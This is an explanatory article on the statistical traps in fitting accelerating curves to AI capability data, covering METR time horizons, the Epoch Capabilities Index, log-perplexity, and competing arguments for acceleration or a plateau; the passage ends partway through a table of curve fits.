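# Statistical traps in fitting accelerating trends to AI capability milestones

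## Growth curves, chart axes and the measures of AI progress

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence by plotting a measure of what AI systems can do against their release dates and fitting a curve through the points. Forecasters extend the curve to estimate when AI will reach a higher level of ability, so their estimates depend heavily on whether it bends upward. Some analysts hold that progress has sped up since about 2024, some that growth is steady or nearing a plateau, and some that the data are too thin to decide. The disagreement is partly statistical, because the choice of events, tests, AI models, axes and curves can make a steady trend look like an accelerating one or hide a real change of pace.

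### Five kinds of growth

| Growth | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Lengthens |
| Exponential | y = a · 2^(t/D) | Constant, equal to D |
| Superexponential (one example) | y = a · 2^(t/D + ct²), with c above 0 | Keeps shortening |
| Hyperbolic | y = a / (t₀ − t) | Halves with each doubling |
| Logistic | y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Lengthens; no doubling is possible above half the ceiling |

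Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so going from 10 to 20 takes as long as going from 20 to 30, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor every year, so the doubling time stays constant.

Superexponential growth is any growth whose doubling time keeps shortening. The example in the table stays finite at every date, but hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at the date t₀. Each hyperbolic doubling takes half the time remaining before t₀. With eight years left, the next doubling takes four years, the one after that two, then one, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit inside the eight years. No real quantity can double infinitely many times, so even a hyperbolic curve that fits past data well must stop fitting at some point before t₀.

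A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling K. It stops steepening at its inflection point, the date m, when it reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, it is almost identical to an exponential with growth rate r. Its growth rate at a value y is r(1 − y/K), so at a tenth of the ceiling the rate is already a tenth below r. The yearly gains therefore increase until the halfway point, even though the growth rate falls from the start.

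### Linear and logarithmic axes

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a chart ten centimetres high with a linear axis, the point for year 10 is at the top, the point for year 9 is at five centimetres and the point for year 8 is at two and a half. The first six points, from 1 to 32, lie within about three millimetres of the bottom. On a logarithmic axis of the same height, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, each point is one centimetre above the one before, so the series forms a straight line.

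The linear version appears to lie flat for years and then take off. The position of this turn, often called the "knee" of the curve, depends on where the chart ends, so its date does not mark a change in the series that needs a cause. If the knee is the point where the drawn line reaches an angle of 45 degrees, it falls a little after year 7 on the ten-year chart. When the same series is cut off at year 5 and redrawn to fill the square, the knee moves to a little after year 3. When the series is extended to year 20, the knee moves to just after year 16, and year 7 lies on a stretch too low to see. The knee moves because 2^(t+1) equals 2 · 2^t, so moving one year to the right has the same effect as doubling the vertical scale, and every stretch of an exponential is a magnified copy of every earlier stretch of the same length.

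This problem is severe in real AI data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts the time horizon at two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025), a 3,300-fold rise, or a little under twelve doublings. On a linear chart ten centimetres tall with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would be 0.03 millimetres above the bottom.

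A bend on a logarithmic axis shows that the growth rate is changing. If the line steepens, the doubling time is shortening. Linear and logistic growth both flatten on this axis, while hyperbolic growth curves upward until it is vertical. A logarithmic axis is therefore the natural choice for detecting acceleration, provided that equal multiples of the measure represent equal progress, which is disputed for time horizon.

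The names of curves can also be ambiguous, because analysts often take the logarithm of the data before fitting. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, fits curves to the logarithm of time horizon. Its "linear" curve is therefore exponential in hours, and its "exponential" curve is superexponential in hours. A reader who sees that "an exponential fits best" needs to know whether the curve is exponential in the original data or in its logarithm.

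### What people mean by acceleration

Much of the argument over whether AI is accelerating comes from using "accelerating" to mean different things. One meaning is that yearly gains are getting larger. If models can handle one-hour tasks today and the length doubles every seven months, they will handle 3.3-hour tasks in a year and 10.8-hour tasks in two years. The gain is 2.3 hours in the first year and 7.5 hours in the second, although the growth rate is constant. Yearly gains get larger in any exponential growth, so they can't show that the growth rate has changed.

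Strictly, acceleration means a rising growth rate, which appears as a shorter doubling time. The post *METR Time Horizons* equates doubling every seven months with growing about 3.3-fold a year, and doubling every three and a half months with growing about tenfold. Going from o3's 110-minute time horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes six and a half doublings, so the forecast is nearly four years at the slower pace and less than two at the faster one.

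A one-off jump in capability does not change the doubling time. For example, a new technique might make models four times better at once, after which they improve at the old rate. If the doubling time is seven months, the trend would then remain fourteen months ahead of its former schedule.

A single straight line fitted across such a jump is too steep. Suppose that models come out at even intervals over two years, with a fourfold jump in the middle and a doubling time of seven months both before and after it. A straight line through the logarithms of all the points then gives a doubling time of about 3.7 months. To separate the jump from the steady growth, Epoch AI included among its curves a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all others. The two lines can differ in level, slope or both. Finding the date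 of a break is harder when nobody has specified it in advance, and there are separate methods for it.

### Fitting a trend and comparing fits

An exponential curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so fitting one means fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data. The usual method, ordinary least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If the natural logarithm rises by s per day along the line, the doubling time in days is ln 2 / s, or about 0.693 / s.

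Kwa and colleagues fitted the logarithm of time horizon to release date in this way and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about 3.4-fold growth a year. Taking logarithms changes how much each point affects the fit. On the logarithmic scale, missing a model's horizon by a factor of two counts the same whether the horizon is two seconds or two hours, whereas on the raw scale the newest few models would almost entirely determine the fit.

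The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. It comes from a bootstrap that drew 10,000 resamples of the task families, the tasks and the models' attempts, and recalculated the slope each time. Every resample used the same list of models and a straight-line fit, so the interval doesn't measure how much the doubling time would change with other models or a bent line.

The most familiar measure for comparing how well curves fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in the points that a curve accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit. When METR (2026) refitted its trend with a new set of tasks, the doubling time stayed at 196 days and R-squared fell slightly, which METR read as a slightly less linear trend. But R-squared is a weak test of straightness, because almost any steadily rising series has a high R-squared when fitted with a straight line. A straight line fitted to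 the parabola y = t² from its flat bottom onward has an R-squared of 0.94, even though the parabola keeps getting steeper.

Adding parameters to a curve never makes its best fit worse, so a fair comparison needs a penalty for complexity, such as the one in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a least-squares fit, BIC is n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n, where n is the number of points, k is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of squared errors. The curve with the lowest value is preferred. With fifteen points, a bent line that has two more parameters than a straight one (a second slope and the date of the bend) must cut the squared error by about 30% to get a lower BIC. BIC ranks only the curves the analyst included, and all of them may be wrong. Its standard form also treats the points as independent, which successive models from the same company may not be.

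Cross-validation judges a curve by how well it predicts data left out of the fit. In a version suited to forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each of eight curves to only the earliest AI models, measured the error on later ones, then added one model to the fitting set and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. A curve that follows noise tends to do badly on this test. But a trend with few models allows few separate tests, and one surprising release can change which curve scores best, so Epoch AI also checked whether dropping single observations would change the ranking. Accurate forecasts over six months also don't guarantee accurate forecasts over six years.

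### METR's time horizon

The measure is based on how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues' original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with lengths from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of them, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the average on a logarithmic scale). Where no such times existed, researchers estimated the length. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

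For each model, METR fits a curve to the chance of success on a task:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula t is the length of the task, not a date. The fit estimates the horizon h and the slope β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β at 1 and a horizon of two hours, the model has a 20% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

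The second step is the regression from the previous section, in which METR plots log h for each model against its release date and fits a line. The two steps are easy to confuse because both involve familiar curves, but only the second describes change over calendar time. The logistic curve in the first step describes how success falls as tasks get longer, and it implies nothing about whether progress will level off over the years.

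METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses some misreadings of time horizon. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, and the AI usually finishes much faster. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, released in 2025, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

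The horizon of any one model is uncertain. METR gives intervals that often span a factor of two in both directions, mainly because the roughly 230 tasks in its current set have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. The trend is more certain than the individual values because it is fitted to the logarithm of h. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every h would be too large by that factor, and all the points would move up the logarithmic axis by the same distance, so the slope of the line and the doubling time would not change.

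A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, supports this. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows or shrinks with task length would be an exception, because it changes the slope of the trend line. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for it.

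### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) covers only a limited range of ability. Early models score near zero if it is hard, and later models all score near the top if it is easy. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to put models from different years on one scale by combining many benchmarks. The index is based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

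Epoch AI gives the formula for a mathematics index it built on the same principle. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The ECI applies the idea to whole benchmarks. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the actual results.

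This lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose a is 1 throughout. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the same benchmark, which places it two units above the old one. The newer model scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark is two units more difficult than the easy one. A third model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 88%, which places it four units above the old model.

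The units are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does multiplying them all by a positive constant and dividing a by that constant. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, with GPT-5 at 150. In its data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.1 (interval 151.3 to 155.1), and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, from the following month, scores 155.1 (interval 153.0 to 157.2). The difference between neighbouring models is often about as large as the uncertainty in each score.

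It makes no sense to say that an ECI score of 165 is 10% better than 150, or to ask how long the ECI takes to double. Acceleration on this index means a rise in the number of points gained per year. METR's time-horizon formula has the same structure as the ECI's, with log h in place of the ability θ and log t in place of the difficulty b, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. The main difference, as Kwa and colleagues point out, is that METR bases difficulty on human working times, whereas item response theory infers it from the test takers' own results.

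### Log-perplexity

The ECI and time horizon measure how finished models perform on tasks. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures models at an earlier stage, pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Repeating this for each token in the test text gives a set of probabilities, and log-perplexity is the average of their negative natural logarithms.

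A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total, and a token at one eighth adds 2.08. The average of these two is 1.39. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better because they mean the model gave higher probability to the text that actually came next. A perfect model would have an average of zero, but real text contains things nobody could foresee, so the average has a floor above zero and no downward trend can continue forever.

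*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats prediction as equivalent to compression. Under an ideal code, a token with a probability of one eighth takes three bits to store and a token with a probability of one half takes one, so a better predictor can store the same text in fewer bits. The measure is already logarithmic. A fall of 0.1 nats means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has risen by about 10%, whatever the starting level. As with the ECI, there is no doubling time, and acceleration would appear as a steeper fall.

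Scores are comparable only when the test text stays the same, as it does in the series OpenAI published in November 2026. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was not part of their training data. Comparing models from different companies is harder. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that scores also depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

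The measure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company can therefore make its models much better at tasks while barely changing their log-perplexity. By Mowshowitz's reading of the OpenAI series, this happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which scored about the same despite coming out almost three years apart.

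## The case that AI progress has sped up

The view that AI progress has accelerated rests mainly on two findings. METR estimates that the doubling time for recent models is about half that for the whole period since 2019, and Epoch AI found faster progress on three of the four measures it studied. Some supporters also have a theoretical reason to expect doubling times to keep shortening.

### METR's doubling times

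METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months, based on models from 2019 to early 2025 and the original 170 tasks. The same report noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, though *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six models supported that estimate. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

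In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a revised set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. The time horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, it doubled every 89 days, or grew about 17-fold a year, compared with a doubling time of 109 days on the old tasks. METR gave no interval for the 89-day estimate.

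The individual models show the same change. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and the first GPT-4 had one of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, a doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, a doubling every five months since GPT-4.

METR changed the tasks again in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

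These headline figures aren't directly comparable. The seven-month figure is based on six years of models and the 89-day figure on two, while the 3.6-month figure (about 110 days) is based on different tasks. The rise from 89 to 110 days therefore doesn't show that progress slowed during 2026. The fall from seven months to 89 days isn't a clean measure of acceleration either, because METR changed both the tasks and the period.

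A fairer comparison keeps the tasks the same and changes only the period. On METR's old tasks, the doubling time is 196 days for all models, 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024. The acceleration is therefore visible on the old tasks too, although the revision made it look larger.

Comparisons of forecasts with later results also point to a faster pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a prediction from January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for a possible speed-up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If horizons doubled every seven months, going from five hours to 12 would have taken almost nine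 months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to tell the strongest models apart. It includes the horizon of about 6.4 hours that the seven-month pace implies.

Other measures show a speed-up too. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's recent progress at about twice its earlier pace. OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen faster since early 2026.

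Revenue is weaker evidence. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and combined growth speeds up as the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total, even if each company grows at a constant rate. For example, if a company with revenue of 90 grows 3.5-fold a year and one with revenue of 10 grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

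### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A doubling time for recent models depends on where the analyst starts the recent period. Epoch AI reduced this problem in its April 2026 study by comparing whole curves and judging each by its predictions. The study used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index that combines several tests, from school competition problems to the research-level FrontierMath;
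- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, t is the number of years since the first model, and the other letters are constants that the fit estimates.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group |
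| Piecewise line | A line with at most one breakpoint, if BIC favours it | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

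The choice of models can also create a false acceleration, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version included only record-setting models, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third assigned each day the best score so far, which stays flat between releases and then jumps. The fourth used straight lines between successive records instead. Daily values give equally long periods equal weight, regardless of how many models were released in them. This matters because frequent releases can look like fast progress.

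Epoch AI then ran its cross-validation, adding one observation to the fitting window at a time. The first fits used models up to January 2024 for time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured errors on the next point alone and over three, six, nine and twelve months. It chose six months as the main test before seeing the results, which kept it from picking whichever forecast period favoured a particular curve.

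Epoch AI repeated the ranking with single models or blocks of days left out. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best-performing curves. It describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in all four versions of the data. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, and their line was also about two to three times steeper. Because the lines are separate, the jump doesn't inflate the slope. For time horizon, that increase in slope would shorten a seven-month doubling time to between 2.3 and 3.5 months.

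The split has two more parameters than a single line, but the extra parameters gave it no automatic advantage in this test. The result is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a short doubling time for the latest models is.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a change.

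The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Companies can use those checks to train models by reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Those results give some support to Epoch AI's caution because they show that models are weaker at tasks needing judgement, but they don't measure how fast models are improving at those tasks.

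Epoch AI could not determine the cause of the speed-up or its exact rate. Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, so the label "reasoning" covers several changes. On each measure, other upward-bending curves also predicted well, but their forecasts for the future differ widely.

If the time horizon is now 12 hours and keeps doubling every 3.5 months, it will be about 1,400 hours, or eight working months, in two years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon will be about twelve working years by then, and it will become infinite before the end of the third year. The two paths are hard to tell apart at first, because the second doubling takes 3.5 months at the constant pace and 3.15 months at the accelerating one.

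### The argument for superexponential horizons

One informal argument for the faster path, which Todd describes as widely held, is that planning and error correction are general skills, so an AI that has them well enough to finish tasks lasting several weeks should also be able to finish tasks lasting several months. In a simple model where an AI makes fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of work, its horizon doubles whenever that rate halves. Steady exponential growth requires the rate to halve at regular intervals. An AI that learned to catch most of its own errors would cut the rate much faster, which could shorten doubling times.

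A commenter on Todd's post objects that people do not improve in this way. Being able to complete a feature in several weeks does not make a junior software developer as good as a senior one at guiding a large project for years. Longer projects may need additional skills, in which case an AI would have to learn those too.

A more formal argument is based on comparing AI with people at every task length. METR's horizon uses a fixed 50% success rate, but people also fail at some tasks, and more often at long ones. The human-relative horizon is the longest task length at which an AI succeeds at least as often as people do. If an AI eventually matches people at every length, this horizon becomes infinite. An exponential is finite at every date, so the horizon would have to grow faster than any exponential at some point.

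METR's success curve shows how this can happen. Let h and β be the AI's 50% horizon and slope, as before, and let H and γ be the same quantities for people. If people's success falls more slowly with task length, γ is smaller than β. The two success rates are equal at the length T where β(log h − log T) = γ(log H − log T). Solving for T gives the human-relative horizon:

T = H · (h/H)^(β/(β − γ))

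Suppose that H is 10 hours, γ is 0.5 and h is 20 hours. The AI's slope then has a very large effect:

| AI's slope β | AI's 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 0.75 | 20 hours | 80 hours |
| 0.6 | 20 hours | 640 hours |
| 0.55 | 20 hours | 20,480 hours |
| 0.5 | 20 hours | Infinite |

As β approaches γ, the exponent grows without limit. When the two slopes are equal, the AI outperforms people at every task length because its 50% horizon is longer. If β falls at a constant rate, even the logarithm of the human-relative horizon grows hyperbolically.

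The argument has two main premises. The first is that people's success rate falls measurably as tasks get longer, and the second is that AI will match that rate at every task length by some finite date. Anyone who expects AI to match people at all such tasks accepts the second premise. If both premises hold, it follows that the human-relative horizon diverges.

Extrapolating from this argument is much harder, because the human-relative horizon could grow exponentially for years and diverge only during the last few doublings. The argument therefore provides neither a date nor a current growth rate. It also doesn't imply that METR's own trend will bend upward. In the example, the AI's 50% horizon stays at 20 hours while its human-relative horizon goes from 40 hours to infinity.

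The result is also extremely sensitive to how well people perform. With β at 0.55, the AI's human-relative horizon would fall from 20,480 hours to 20 if better-paid or more experienced people had a 50% horizon of 20 hours instead of 10. Large and infinite values also rely on the assumption that the success curves keep their shape at task lengths nobody has tested.

Evidence that AI's slope is approaching people's is also weak. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and compared METR's original method, which estimates a slope for each system, with one that gives every system the same slope. The shared slope predicted left-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. This suggests that much of the apparent difference between the systems' slopes is noise, though it doesn't prove that the slopes are equal. A forecast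 that extends a trend in the slopes would extend that noise too.

### Forecasts that build on the faster pace

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, inferred from recent acceleration that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). SAR, the group's main forecasting target, is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

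METR's assessment of Anthropic was their largest single source. From it, they estimated that AI itself had made progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then used several methods to forecast SAR:

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Forecast for SAR |
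|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent gains in judging which research to pursue, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported productivity gains, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing productivity gain from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
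| Tom Davidson's toy model | Runaway progress from better software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated paths that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The research-taste forecast assumes no further acceleration from automation and still gives a date in 2027. The conclusion therefore depends less on a superexponential curve than on whether the recent pace is real and lasts another year. The filtered model includes further automation, and its date moves later when its paths must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026.

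The six methods give similar dates, but they are not independent. Several use the same estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Others use the company's data or its staff's reports of their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic and that their quickly published modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Todd gives a reason to worry about self-reports. Anthropic's researchers said the company's Mythos model made them about four times as productive, whereas Greenblatt estimated 1.6 times, and an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated their gains from AI.

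Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses another method to reach a high figure for how much research work it takes to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the work, so this speed-up takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff report a gain of about twelve. The calculation depends heavily on the square-root assumption and on AI being the cause of the whole speed-up.

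Results from everyday research are much less dramatic. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that analysts infer from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts, so the results differ in growth rate as well as level.

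Even if AI soon automates AI research, progress might not keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the recent speed-up as strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an increasing rate until it far exceeds human ability. An explosion requires each gain in ability to produce enough extra research to make the next gain come sooner, even with no increase in computing power. Anthropic's doubled pace is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any large speed-up, but Davidson still thinks a shortage could slow progress later.

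## The case that growth is steady or nearing a plateau

Analysts who doubt that AI progress has entered a lasting faster phase make two very different forecasts. Some think time horizons still follow the long-run exponential trend, doubling about every seven months, and that the steep stretch since 2024 was a one-time gain. Others think growth is already levelling off. Over the next five years, steady growth would make horizons almost 400 times as long, while a plateau would leave them roughly where they are.

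### The long-run exponential

The main evidence for steady growth is that a plain exponential fits the older data well. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, though time horizons differ greatly between fields.

That comparison stops in March 2025 and includes only the first few reasoning models, so it can't show what happened afterwards. Anyone who thinks growth is steady still has to explain why the newest models lie above the old line.

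The recent trend may look steeper than it is partly because METR's method overstates the newest horizons. METR (2026) tried about a dozen other ways of turning successes and failures into a horizon, and most of them shortened the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%. METR had already corrected a fitting mistake that had lengthened recent horizons by more than older ones.

However, the effect is too small to bring the doubling time back to the long-run figure of 196 days. Two years of doubling every 89 days is about 8.2 doublings. Cutting the last horizon by 35% removes 0.6 of a doubling, which raises the average doubling time to 96 days. Even a 60% cut, the most that METR thought errors in the human task times could justify, raises it only to 106 days.

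### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

A better explanation is that companies increased the computing power used for reinforcement learning much faster than they could increase their training budgets, which was possible because they started from a very low level. Suppose a company's computing power for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while its computing power for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of that amount and grows 40-fold a year. Reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining after two years. A third year at those rates would require the company's total computing power to grow 22-fold. Once it has caught up, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the budget.

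If that was the source of the speed-up, the doubling time should return to about seven months, while the gains already made remain. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about 11 times as long as the old trend implies, or two years ahead of it. One year of doubling every four months would leave them nine months ahead. On a logarithmic axis, the line would steepen for a while and then run parallel to the old trend.

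Epoch AI found that reasoning models account for the faster progress, but a steeper trend line for these models doesn't show whether the faster pace will last. Progress had also been slow just before they appeared. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about nine minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, which is less than one doubling in 14 months. A trend line that starts in 2024 therefore starts from a low point, and some of the later growth made up for the earlier slow period.

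Some proponents expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still put the doubling time at 3.6 months. That estimate shows no sign of a slowdown, but it doesn't rule out a recent one, because a figure fitted to models from a long period would barely change if growth had slowed only in the last few months.

The faster fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity since early 2026 is a harder problem for this explanation. A surge in reinforcement learning can't directly explain that fall, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The surge could still explain the steepening of 2024 and 2025, with a different cause afterwards.

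The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's internal horizon somewhat supports the steady view, but the record covers only four months at one company. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% were impossible, an AI would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its measured 80% horizon could stay short even as it improved quickly on the possible tasks.

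### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

The best-known statistical case for a plateau comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They took METR's estimates for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid to the horizon:

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the timing. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a sigmoid's inflection point would lie far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated it at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so less than one doubling would have remained.

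Growth had slowed in the data they used. From GPT-4o to o3, released in April 2025, the horizon rose from about nine minutes to 92, doubling roughly every 100 days. Over the next seven months it rose only to 162 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, doubling roughly every 270 days.

Ge and colleagues also built a model with two components, to explain why growth could look exponential for years and then stop. One component is the ability of the base model, which comes from pretraining and other training without reasoning. The other is the extra ability that comes from training in reasoning:

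h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The reasoning term r is zero for models without reasoning. Because the two components multiply, reasoning improves a strong base model by more minutes than it does a weak one. When both b and r are sigmoids, the base component has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component on 6 June 2026. On this account, progress in base models was slowing just as the introduction of reasoning kept the overall trend going, and only another breakthrough of similar size would keep it going again.

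They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between each curve and METR's estimates. Its square root gives the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
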